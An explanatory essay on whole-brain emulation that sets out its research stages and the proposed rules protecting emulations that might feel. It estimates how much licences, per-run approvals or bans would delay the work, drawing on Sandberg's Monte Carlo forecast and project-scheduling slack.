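# Which stages of brain emulation research would welfare rules delay, and by how much?

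## The stages of brain emulation and why welfare rules might slow them

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software that reproduces its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to write a software model that behaves much as the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a roadmap for this in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), and the field still uses its definitions. The field is small, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that fewer than 500 people work directly on its aims. No model of any animal yet has all the parts Schons thinks an emulation needs, which include a full wiring diagram, the influence of hormones, and connections that change with experience (*Building Brains on a Computer*).

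Software that works the way a brain does might also be able to feel. This is why welfare rules are worth considering, meaning laws, funding conditions or professional norms that protect an emulation or a research animal from harm. Some people fear that such rules would slow the research. Whether they would depends on what each step of the research involves.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches outputs without necessarily reproducing what caused them, from an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may learn to write in the diarist's style and voice the diarist's opinions, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's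 brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let a system have an internal state $x$ that changes under inputs $I$ by a rule $f$, and let it produce outputs $O$ by a rule $g$:

$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \quad O(t) = g(x(t))$

A second system, with rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ once the states are matched one to one. This definition is hard to apply to brains because they probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even an excellent copy would drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the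 brain's own noise.

An emulation reproduces the brain's causal processes at a chosen level of detail. This approach assumes that there is a level below which finer detail doesn't matter, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Most experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap put that level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of cells. If no such level exists, emulation may be impossible.

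An emulation must match the brain's inner workings, so a model doesn't qualify just because it is large or is called a "digital twin". In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed. As Schons explains, they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a brain model on data that scientists will collect over five years. That training could produce a very good simulation without making the model's inner workings match the brain's.

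### From tissue to a running brain

The structural work starts with a dead brain. Researchers preserve it with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice under an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until light microscopes can pick out the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them. People correct its mistakes by hand, such as splitting one neuron into several or merging two into one, in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

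A connectome leaves out much of how each neuron behaves, such as how readily it fires and in what rhythm. To measure this, researchers record from live animals, either by inserting electrodes or by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them under a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest of the network responds. This work can proceed alongside the work on dead tissue, but if one animal is to supply both kinds of data, the recording has to come first because scanning destroys the brain. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope.

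Schons says the hardware needed to run models of large brains is limited more by memory and the speed at which data moves between chips than by raw calculation. But he does not regard hardware as the main obstacle to emulation. Chips from the 1980s could have run simple versions of all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, yet there is still no really good model of the worm. Researchers lack data for fitting, which means adjusting a model's unknown numbers until its activity matches recorded activity. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and detailed versions often have millions.

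Once fitted, the model can run as a whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons. It becomes an integrated emulation when it is connected to a real or virtual body and surroundings, so that its senses receive input and its motor signals produce movement. Researchers then validate the model by comparing its activity with recordings they did not use for fitting, and its movements with the animal's. A mismatch may come from missing structure, too little data or a bad modelling choice. In each case, the team must repair the model and run it again, and nobody knows in advance how many times this will be necessary.

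### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom group the necessary technology into three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and simulation. Simulation here means running the model on adequate hardware with a body and environment, not just matching the brain's outputs. The stages of emulation research fit this scheme fairly well.

| Stage | Capability in the 2008 roadmap | What researchers are working on |
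|---|---|---|
| Preserving tissue | Scanning | A dead brain |
| Scanning | Scanning | Slices or blocks of dead tissue |
| Tracing the connectome | Translation | Images |
| Living recording | None of the three; supporting neuroscience | A live animal |
| Building computers | Simulation | Hardware |
| Fitting | Translation | A model, run in part or whole |
| Running an integrated emulation | Simulation | A whole model with a body, running |
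| Validation and repair | None of the three; supporting methods | The same model, run again under test |

Recording from live animals has become more central to plans for brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers might deduce what a neuron does from a sufficiently good scan, and they made demonstrating this one of their milestones. Zanichelli and colleagues still list it as unsolved. Their version of the three capabilities begins with recording brain function, followed by mapping structure, and then emulation and embodiment.

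The roadmap also defines levels of success. At levels 1 and 2, researchers have only data: a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. Level 3 is the first with a running brain model, which shows activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state. A level 4 model shows the full range of the species' behaviour and learning, and a level 5 model resembles one particular brain more than any other. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, which would put them at level 4, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals.

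Level 6 covers three further achievements: filling a person's social role, having subjective experience, and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom leave these aside and caution that it is not obvious how these achievements relate to levels 4 and 5. This uncertainty matters for welfare because a level 3 model in a waking state might already have experiences, and a level 5 model might have none.

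They expect the work to fall into two phases. In the first, researchers settle which level of detail matters, build simulated bodies, and test their methods on small systems whose workings they already know. The second begins with an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model with little human help. Researchers then scale up through a series of animals.

The series starts with a worm such as *C. elegans*, though Sandberg and Bostrom allow that this step might turn out to be unnecessary. An insect or a snail comes next, and researchers could train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the copy remembers. Mice or rats would show whether the approach works on mammalian anatomy. A mouse has around 70 million neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a fruit fly. Larger mammals would show how well memory, skills and individuality survive the copying, and would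 let researchers study safety before anyone attempts a human. Much of the list of stages repeats for each new species. The case for protecting the copy is weakest at the start of the series, where it is least clear that the original animal feels anything.

### Why a copy might feel

In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) offers the best-known argument that a faithful copy would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many. Sudden loss would mean that a person's whole experience depended on one tiny component. Gradual loss would mean that the person at some point had badly degraded experiences while sincerely insisting that nothing had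 changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that experience would most likely still be present when the whole brain is electronic. On this view, consciousness depends on causal organisation, which an emulation copies but a simulation need not.

Biological theorists disagree, holding that only living tissue can be conscious and so no emulation feels anything. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers Chalmers's argument the strongest against this view, but thinks it can be resisted if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite a 2020 survey in which about 50 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, while 22 per cent rejected or leaned against it. In a separate survey of consciousness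 scientists, 67 per cent thought machines could be conscious and 12 per cent thought they could not. Both surveys concerned machines in general, and an emulation is presumably a stronger candidate for consciousness than most. Bradley and Saad suggest that it would be reasonable to put the probability that a human emulation is conscious at one half or more, and unreasonable to put it below 1 per cent.

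Suffering requires more than consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger for further conditions, including a model of oneself and the capacity for states that feel bad. A faithful copy of an animal that can suffer would probably meet these conditions, because it would include whatever produces pain in the animal. If it is unclear whether an animal has feelings, it is also unclear whether its copy would, and Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accordingly treats the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg also warned that flawed early scans might yield brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of".

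### What delay could cost

There are medical and safety arguments against slowing emulation research. Emulations might let doctors test psychiatric and neurological treatments in software first, so delaying emulation could delay those treatments. On safety, Zanichelli and colleagues report a hope that AI systems built on the brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values. Daniel Eth compares three routes to human-level AI (building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a brain) and prefers emulation to loose imitation because he considers it safer. People who think emulation is the safer route have a strong reason to avoid delay, because a more dangerous kind of AI might otherwise be developed first.

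Schons came to the field with much the same motive. He has since become less sure of it because AI is moving so quickly. His optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Bradley and Saad consider a version of the worry in which a careful developer falls behind careless rivals. They answer that if every developer reasons this way, together they create the race they fear. Neither side can take its argument much further without knowing how long the delay would be, because a decade's delay is a more serious objection than a month's.

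The technical literature does not estimate how long welfare rules would delay brain emulation. The Oxford workshop avoided ethics, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave it out. Rules that protect emulations would apply only at stages where a mind may be running, not while a microscope images dead tissue. (Rules for research animals apply to recordings from living animals.) Even where a rule applies, it delays the finished emulation only if the rest of the work has to wait for that stage. Suppose a regulator takes six months to approve the first run of a complete mouse model. If the team applies early, and the connectome is still two years from completion when approval comes through, the emulation is not delayed. If everything else is ready when the team applies, the emulation arrives six months late.

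## What welfare rules would forbid or require

No country, funder or laboratory appears to have a binding rule that protects emulations, although a laboratory could have an unpublished policy. The public efforts are voluntary. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* gives principles for developing emulation responsibly, but the foundation cannot make anyone else follow them. The company Conscium has issued an open letter calling for responsible conduct in research that might lead to conscious machines, according to the newsletter *Digital minds in 2025*.

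At least some researchers who run brain models assume they may do as they like. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 paper that used a supercomputer to model the brain networks behind the progression of Parkinson's disease. The paper remarks in passing that virtual interventions, unlike interventions on human subjects, have no limits. Regulators have had chances to address artificial suffering. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) reports that the European Commission's expert group on AI, on which he sat from 2018 to 2020, deliberately removed the risk of such suffering from its final documents. He blames industry lobbyists for most of this.

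The closest field to brain emulation is research on neural organoids, small three-dimensional models of brain tissue grown from stem cells. *Moral limits of brain organoid research* describes Australian and American rules that protect cell donors but ignore the organoid's welfare. In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), a British advisory body, was still proposing ways to fill gaps in the governance of this research. Its *Neural organoids Report Recommendations* recommend guidance on which features of a model or experiment may indicate developing sentience. Since such guidance is still lacking for living human neurons, it is not surprising that it is lacking for software too, and any estimate of delay has to start from proposed rules.

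### The proposals

The mildest rule is the principle of analogy for virtual animals, which Sandberg proposed in 2014. Researchers should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). The principle applies to running emulations, from the first run, and how strict it is depends on the animal. Sandberg (2015) suggests in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* that an experiment too painful to do on a living mouse may also be too painful to do on an emulated one. The principle is a response to uncertainty about whether emulations can feel, so good evidence that they feel nothing would remove the reason for it.

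The analogy also covers switching a copy off. Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to withdraw life support from a person in a certain condition, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. He says laboratories might end up with many emulated "patients" that use computing resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure.

Metzinger's proposal is much stricter. He wants an immediate global ban, until 2050, on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on an enormous scale, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. On a literal reading, the ban would cover more than running a model. It would also forbid scanning a brain in order to build a conscious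 copy.

Metzinger would let new evidence lift the ban before 2050, extend it or narrow it. As a start, he gives four conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that feel bad, and be unable to see those states as mere products of its own processing. A builder who could rule out any one of these could rule out suffering. This is little help to people who build emulations, because leaving out part of what the brain does defeats the purpose of copying it. Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

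In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) seeks precautions proportionate to the risk. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and is rich enough to identify what might harm it and what precautions would help. An "investigation priority" does not meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activities affect it in ways that would matter if it were one.

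Birch would require a licence for any company that tries to create an artificial sentience candidate, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one. To get the licence, the company would have to sign up to a code of good practice. He tentatively suggests that the code require a written rationale weighing benefits against risks, an independent panel to assess it, and openness about the number and type of candidates the work produces. Companies would also have to publish at once any behaviour in their systems that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. Much emulation research happens in universities and institutes, so a regulator would have to extend the scheme beyond companies to cover it.

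The licence would take effect early, because Birch thinks regulation should stay ahead of the technology and account for credible future risks as well as present ones. The scheme sets no end date. Citizens' panels or similar bodies would judge how strict the precautions should be, and would review this periodically and whenever important new evidence appeared.

A strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent addresses a different worry, that people may be unable to tell what a digital mind feels. It would permit a potentially conscious system only if a gradual replacement like the one Chalmers imagines could, in principle, turn a normally functioning human brain into that system. The argument is that the system's experiences must then be similar to the human's, because otherwise swapping parts back and forth could switch a person's experiences between two very different kinds without the person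 noticing. Developers could not pass this test by removing the system's capacity for pain, because the system would then no longer match a normal human. They would have to monitor each permitted system and keep it out of states that have the functional signs of suffering.

This strategy favours emulation over other routes to digital minds, but its strict form fits poorly with the 2008 roadmap's series of animals. A finished human emulation might pass the test, but a mouse emulation that might be conscious would fail, because no such sequence of replacements links a human brain to a mouse brain. A half-fitted human model would presumably fail as well, since it does not yet work as any normal human brain does. Someone could extend the test to animals, but the original proposal leaves that for later research.

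Bradley and Saad, who devised the strategy, were less hopeful by 2025. They point out that a human emulation would spend much of its development in states far outside the normal human range, where nobody could be sure of recognising suffering. They use an imagined human emulation, Emma, to describe ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while making such a system safe, including deceiving it, confining it and destroying its copies. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until someone resolves these problems.

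The most direct policy considered is a global moratorium on emulations and deep-learning systems more advanced than current frontier models. It would last at least until there was an adequate plan for both aligning such systems with human values and treating them ethically. Proof that emulations are conscious would therefore not end the moratorium and, if anything, would strengthen the case for keeping it. It is also unclear which emulations it would cover, because "more advanced" could mean more capable or more like an animal. A mouse emulation would be far less capable than a current chatbot but far more like an animal.

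Bradley and Saad admit that a moratorium may be unrealistic, and they suggest exploring four milder policies: prohibitions on particular architectures, funding for research on safety and consciousness, legal protections, and taxes. One possible tax would rise with the number of signs of moral status a system shows and with how badly its users would be treating it if those signs were genuine. This tax would make each run more expensive without requiring anyone to wait for permission, so it would delay emulation only by using up money.

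### Four kinds of rule

How much a rule delays research depends mostly on how often it makes researchers stop and wait. The proposals fall into four kinds on that basis, although a real law could combine them.

*Conditions on how a run is done* require no permission. Researchers may start when they like, provided that they avoid certain treatment or take certain precautions. Sandberg's principle works this way, and so does the monitoring in Access, Monitor, Prevent. The organoid paper offers a more detailed model. It would allow research on possibly conscious tissue if:

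- the purpose is important enough to outweigh the harm;
- material that cannot feel would not do the job;
- researchers use as few organoids as the question needs;
- the organoids have no more capacity for suffering than the research needs;
- the design minimises suffering;
- the work causes no severe long-term suffering, except for some critically important purpose.

A laboratory could adapt most of this to software by running the simplest adequate model as few times as possible.

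*A programme licence* is one approval for a whole series of experiments. Birch's scheme is the clearest example. His licence depends on a code of practice, so it would come with conditions.

*Approval of each run* would require a new decision for every run. None of the proposals explicitly asks for this, but two could end up requiring it. Birch's independent panel might assess a rationale for the whole programme or for every experiment, and his book does not specify which. Under Access, Monitor, Prevent, each new system has to pass the test before anyone creates it, and a regulator might decide that a model with altered parameters is a new system. Fitting involves many such changes, so it could then require many approvals.

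*A ban until some question is answered* stops the work for everyone. Metzinger's ban has a date attached, unlike Bradley and Saad's moratorium. Birch thinks a moratorium deserves discussion, but he criticises the word "knowingly" in Metzinger's version. That wording would excuse researchers who sincerely believe their work carries no risk, though a drunk driver is not excused for believing that he is driving safely. Birch suggests that a moratorium could instead cover every clear route to a sentience candidate, including any neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal that is itself a sentience candidate.

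The table sets the four kinds of rule against the stages of the research. It assumes that the species is one the rule protects.

| Stage | Conditions on how a run is done | Programme licence | Approval of each run | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving, scanning and tracing | None | None | None | None if the ban covers running; possibly all work if it covers research that aims at consciousness |
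| Living recording | None; animal-experiment law applies | None; animal-experiment law applies | None; animal-experiment law applies | As above |
| Building computers | None | None | None | None for general-purpose machines |
| Fitting | Limits on stimuli and on damaging settings, once the model might feel | One approval before the first such model runs | Possibly one for every new set of parameters | Stops once the model might feel |
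| Running an integrated emulation | Monitoring; limits on painful treatment and perhaps on switching off | The same approval, if its terms cover a body and surroundings | One before each run | Stops |
| Validation and repair | Limits on harmful tests; care for damaged copies | The same approval, unless the plan changes | One for each test after each repair | Stops |

Most of the table's first three rows are empty because no emulation is running at those stages. The exception is Metzinger's ban, which is worded to depend on the researchers' aims. Connectomes have many uses besides emulation, so his ban would allow a laboratory to map a brain to study disease but might forbid identical work for an openly declared emulation project. A regulator could avoid this inconsistency by banning the running of a model instead.

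The entry for fitting depends on when a partial model might start to feel. One possible answer is Birch's rule for organoids, which would treat an organoid as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. If regulators applied this rule to software, researchers could fit a patch of cortex freely, but a model of the whole brain would be protected.

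### The species at which protection begins

The roadmap's series runs from worms to humans, so how much of it a rule affects depends on the species at which the rule starts. Birch says that precautions should depend on signs of sentience rather than on intelligence or brain size. That seems right for emulations, because a neuron-count threshold would cover the Fudan model but exempt a faithful copy of a fly.

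Birch gives an emulation the same status as the animal it copies, according to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog post on his book. He classes the worm *C. elegans* as an investigation priority, so an emulated worm is one too. An emulated fly would be a sentience candidate, because he counts adult insects as candidates.

| Protection begins with | Birch's category for the animal | Emulations the rule leaves alone |
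|---|---|---|
| Worm | Investigation priority | None |
| Fly | Candidate as an adult; investigation priority as a larva | Worm |
| Fish | Candidate as an adult; larvae need more study | Worm, fly |
| Mouse | Candidate | Worm, fly, fish |
| Human | Candidate | All non-human animals |

If protection starts with the worm, the rule applies from researchers' first complete model. If it starts with the mouse, they can build and correct their methods on three simpler animals first, and will know much more about what running a mouse emulation involves by the time they need permission for one. A human threshold would leave all animal emulations unregulated, including those of the larger mammals that the roadmap proposes for safety studies. It would not protect emulated mice, even though most people believe mice can suffer.

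The wording of a law matters for the fly and the fish because researchers often work with young animals. The zebrafish that supplied both recordings and a brain scan was a larva. Birch counts every adult vertebrate as a candidate but says that juvenile and larval stages need further investigation. An emulation of that larva would fall outside a law that protected emulations of "adult fish" but inside one that protected emulations of "fish", although the evidence for protecting it is weaker.

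The proposals differ over the threshold. Metzinger would forbid deliberately creating any artificial self, however rudimentary and regardless of species, which could include an emulated worm if worms turned out to have conscious models of themselves. Bradley and Saad's argument is strongest for human emulations, since many of the ten wrongs they list, such as denying someone political representation, make little sense for a fly. Birch would require a licence for work on sentience candidates and for work with a small risk of creating one, and a strict regulator might include worm emulations because of that risk.

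Under Sandberg's analogy, protection varies with the species being emulated. This makes the analogy flexible but also open to an objection Birch raises against a similar idea. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed giving possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch replies that where laboratory rats have no legal protection, equal treatment would give the AI none either. Likewise, if a legislature wrote Sandberg's principle into law as equality with the original animal, an emulated fly would get only the protection the law gives a living fly, which may be none.

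### Doubts that software can feel

If emulations feel nothing, these rules would protect nobody, and any delay they caused would be a pure loss. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the biological theorists' view that computation without life is not enough for consciousness, which would rule out conscious emulations. The view has serious support, and Seth's essay on the same theme won the 2025 Berggruen Prize, according to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*.

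But Seth's position gives weaker grounds for doubting consciousness in emulations than in chatbots. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. An emulation is about as brain-like as software can be. Seth could still consistently deny that it feels, because it would not be alive.

Other critics object to particular rules. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's moratorium is unsound as he formulates it because his argument rests on a category error. That would count against his ban without settling whether a licence makes sense. A blog post on Birch's book warns that regulating too early could stifle research, shift economic benefits to countries with lighter rules and provoke a backlash. This objection would have some force even if emulations could suffer.

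Advocates of precaution reply that a rule can be justified without proof. Bradley and Saad compare emulations to coma patients who are probably conscious. Putting such patients in states that would hurt them if they were conscious would be wrong, even if they turned out not to be. Bradley and Saad think the argument still holds if the chance of consciousness is 1 per cent, their lowest reasonable estimate for a human emulation. Society does not let drinks companies or airlines impose a 1 per cent risk of serious harm on their customers, and developing an emulation could involve many copies and many lifetimes of experience. Birch adds that early action may be much easier than late action. He asks whether we would go back to the 1950s, if we could, and stop the breeding of super-fast-growing chickens before intensive farming came to depend on them.

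A small chance of suffering is a good reason to avoid needlessly painful tests, but a weaker reason for a decades-long ban. A ban would also harm living animals if emulations could have replaced experiments on them, as Birch thinks they eventually might. He would reject any precaution if a less harmful one reduced the risk enough, and many critics think Metzinger's ban fails this test.

The 1 per cent figure is also for a human emulation, where nobody doubts that the original can feel. For a simpler animal, the chance that an emulation feels is the chance that the original feels multiplied by the chance that a faithful copy of a feeling animal feels too. Someone who puts these at one in five for a fly and one in two for the copy should give an emulated fly a one in ten chance of feeling. A follower of Seth who agrees about the fly but gives the copy only a one in a hundred chance should arrive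 at one in five hundred. The first person has a reasonable case for licensing fly emulations, while the second might accept a few conditions on how people run them but would probably resist anything more.

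## When a delay to one stage delays the whole project

A welfare rule that holds up one stage delays the finished emulation only if the hold-up is longer than that stage's slack, the time it can slip without delaying the whole project. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls this total float. In *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float*, GAO explains that a stage with no float delays the finish date by exactly as much as it slips. The stage that finishes last never has any float, which makes it the bottleneck.

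The slack in emulation research depends on when each stage will finish, which nobody knows. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg therefore treated the dates as random, drew them 100,000 times, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg assumes that a human emulation becomes possible once three things exist: affordable computers that are powerful enough, a technology that can scan at least one human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. If these arrive in years $H$, $S$ and $N$, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, emulation arrives with the last of them:

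$T = \max(H, S, N)$

$H$ is the year in which the project's computing budget first buys enough power to run one emulation in real time. It depends on three random draws. The first is the level of detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required. Sandberg centred this draw on detailed electrical models of neurons, following the 2007 workshop. The second is the budget, which is between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. The third is a curve for future computing power per dollar, which he fitted to historical data and which rises steeply before levelling off. In some scenarios the curve levels off too low for the budget ever to buy enough power.

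Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, sometime in the 30 years after 2014, when research shifts from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort at the scale of whole brains. Sandberg regarded scanning as engineering, comparable to sequencing the human genome, and estimated that it would take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. He used a standard deviation of 30 years for neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to predict because researchers will learn which past projects it resembles only after they have solved much of it.

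He ran the model with computing data from 2006, and again with data from 2001. The shares showing how often each stage arrives last cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives.

| Result | 2006 computing data | 2001 computing data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
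| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Emulation never arrives, for want of hardware | 20% | 51% |

The median of 2064 comes from a 2014 forecast, and Sandberg warned that his model mostly combines his own guesses. Some of these are now out of date. For example, he modelled only processing power because he expected computers to have enough storage many years earlier, but Zanichelli and colleagues now find that memory is the tighter limit. The shares are more useful than the dates for estimating a rule's effect, because they give the chance that a short delay to one stage would delay the whole project.

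Most of the difference in hardware's share between the two runs comes from leaving out scenarios in which emulation never arrives. The 2001 data imply a worse long-run outlook for computers, so emulations that need a great deal of computing power mostly never arrive, which leaves the scenarios in which hardware was fairly easy. If the excluded scenarios are counted as held up by hardware, hardware is the obstacle in about 65 per cent of all scenarios with the 2006 data and 67 per cent with the 2001 data. The shares in the table are still the right ones for estimating delay, because a rule can only delay an emulation that would otherwise arrive.

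### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson praised the exercise but objected to its treatment of hardware. In the version he read, which used the 2001 data, the cost of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040, and a project's available funding never grows. Hanson could accept that costs might fall more slowly, but he found it very implausible that they would soon stop falling for good while artificial computing was still far more expensive than brains, which are themselves far from optimised. He added that a fixed limit on funding seems to imply an end to economic growth.

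Part of Sandberg's assumption is defensible. Simulating a brain's chemistry in software may always cost more than letting the chemistry happen, even if computers become very cheap at other tasks. But this doesn't justify assuming a fixed budget, which Sandberg still did in the later version of his paper, though he suggested using real data on research funding.

That later version does include a test without a floor, in which Sandberg fitted a plain exponential curve, so computers eventually become powerful enough in every scenario. The median arrival moved later, to 2115, because the curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000. In this test, hardware was generally the last thing to arrive.

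Removing the floor therefore doesn't by itself make hardware less of a bottleneck, because scenarios in which emulation never arrives become scenarios in which it arrives late, with hardware last. Faster progress or growing budgets would make hardware less of a bottleneck, since they bring $H$ forward, so scanning or neuroscience finishes last more often. If Hanson is right about budgets, a rule that slows neuroscience is more likely to delay emulation than Sandberg's main run suggests. Schons's view that data, not computing speed, is today's main obstacle supports the same conclusion.

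### How much of a slip gets through

Suppose a rule makes neuroscience finish $d$ years late. The new arrival date is $\max(H, S, N + d)$. Since $N + d$ is never earlier than $N$, this is the same as $\max(T, N + d)$. Subtracting the old date $T$ gives the delay to the whole project:

$\text{delay} = \max(0,\; N + d - T) = \max(0,\; d - s), \quad \text{where } s = T - N$

Here $s$ is the slack in neuroscience. The same formula applies to hardware and scanning. A stage can slip by up to its slack without delaying the project, and each month beyond that delays the project by a month.

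In a random model, a stage's slack varies between scenarios, so the project delay caused by a slip is averaged across them. For a short slip, this average is roughly the length of the slip multiplied by the chance that the stage finishes last. Planners call that chance a criticality index. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks*, a paper on projects with uncertain task times, defines the index for a chain of tasks as the probability that the chain takes at least as long as every other chain.

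With Sandberg's main figures, a one-year slip in neuroscience would delay the project by the full year in 35 per cent of arrivals, and by part of a year in the few scenarios where neuroscience finishes less than a year before the last stage. The average delay is a little over four months, or a little over six with the 2001 data. A one-year slip in scanning would delay the project by about one month on average with the main figures. Slack absorbs a smaller share of longer slips, because they exceed it in more of the scenarios.

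Sandberg counts validation as part of neuroscience, along with experiments and the software that interprets images. So in his model, a rule that slows validation delays emulation mainly when neuroscience is the last part to be ready. If hardware is last, he expects emulations of smaller animals to work long before computers can handle a human brain. A regulator could then spend years considering mouse experiments without delaying human emulation. If neuroscience is last, he thinks the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. Regulators would have had little reason to prepare, and the project would have to wait while they prepared.

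His $T$ is the date when all the ingredients exist. Somebody then has to run the human emulation, test it and repair it, and this work can't be completed, or even properly begun, until hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If it takes $V$ years, the arrival date becomes:

$T = \max(H, S, N) + V$

If $V$ grows by $d$, so does $T$, because no other stage is still running during the human tests. $V$ counts towards $T$ only if the arrival of emulation requires evidence that the copy behaves like the original, rather than just a first run. Rules on testing human emulations can therefore cause delay whichever ingredient came last, and they apply to the emulations with the strongest claim to protection.

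### An example with dates

The dates in this example are invented, and each means the start of the year. Suppose the hardware is ready in 2038, researchers finish validating a mouse emulation (which stands for neuroscience here) in 2041, and the scan of a human brain is complete in 2044. Two years of human testing follow the scan, so the human emulation arrives in 2046. The mouse work has three years of slack, because it could finish as late as 2044 without delaying the human emulation.

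| Change to the plan | Mouse work ends | Human testing starts | Emulation arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2041 | 2044 | 2046 | None |
| Mouse work slips by two years | 2043 | 2044 | 2046 | None |
| Mouse work slips by four years | 2045 | 2045 | 2047 | One year |
| Human testing takes six months longer | 2041 | 2044 | Mid-2046 | Six months |

Six extra months of human testing would therefore delay the emulation more than two extra years of mouse work would. If the mouse work slips by four years and the human tests also take six months longer, together they delay the emulation by eighteen months.

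All the tasks in the mouse work share the three years of slack. In *Float Management*, GAO warns that when one task uses up the slack, later tasks on the same path can no longer slip. It therefore matters a lot whether a regulator licenses the whole programme or approves each run. Suppose an approval takes four months, during which the team can do nothing else. A single licence for all the mouse experiments would use four months of the slack and delay nothing. If every run needed a new approval, the first nine would use up all three years, and each one from the tenth onwards would delay the human emulation by four months. A regulator who checked each application separately against the original plan would wrongly conclude that none of them could delay the human emulation.

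The example also treats the dates as certain, which makes the slack look safer than it is. In *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, GAO describes two parallel strands of work that each have a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36 per cent, so any stage that needs both will probably start late. Suppose the human scan is equally likely to finish in 2042 or 2046, so that its average date is still 2044. A two-year slip in the mouse work would then delay the project by a year if the scan finished in 2042 and not at all if it finished in 2046. The average delay is six months, whereas the calculation with fixed dates gave zero.

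### When stages depend on one another

The formula for a single stage assumes that the other stages are not delayed. A ban as broad as Metzinger's, which could stop scanning as well as running, would break this assumption. In the example, a two-year halt to both the mouse work and the human scan would move the scan to 2046 and the finished emulation to 2048, a delay of the full two years. The same halt to the mouse work alone would not delay the emulation at all.

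Sandberg's model links scanning and neuroscience by giving them the same starting date. Postponing that date by a year delays emulation by a year whenever either of them is the last stage to finish, which is the case for 43 per cent of arrivals with the 2006 data and 68 per cent with the 2001 data. The model leaves out other links. Sandberg suggests, for example, that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience, and vice versa.

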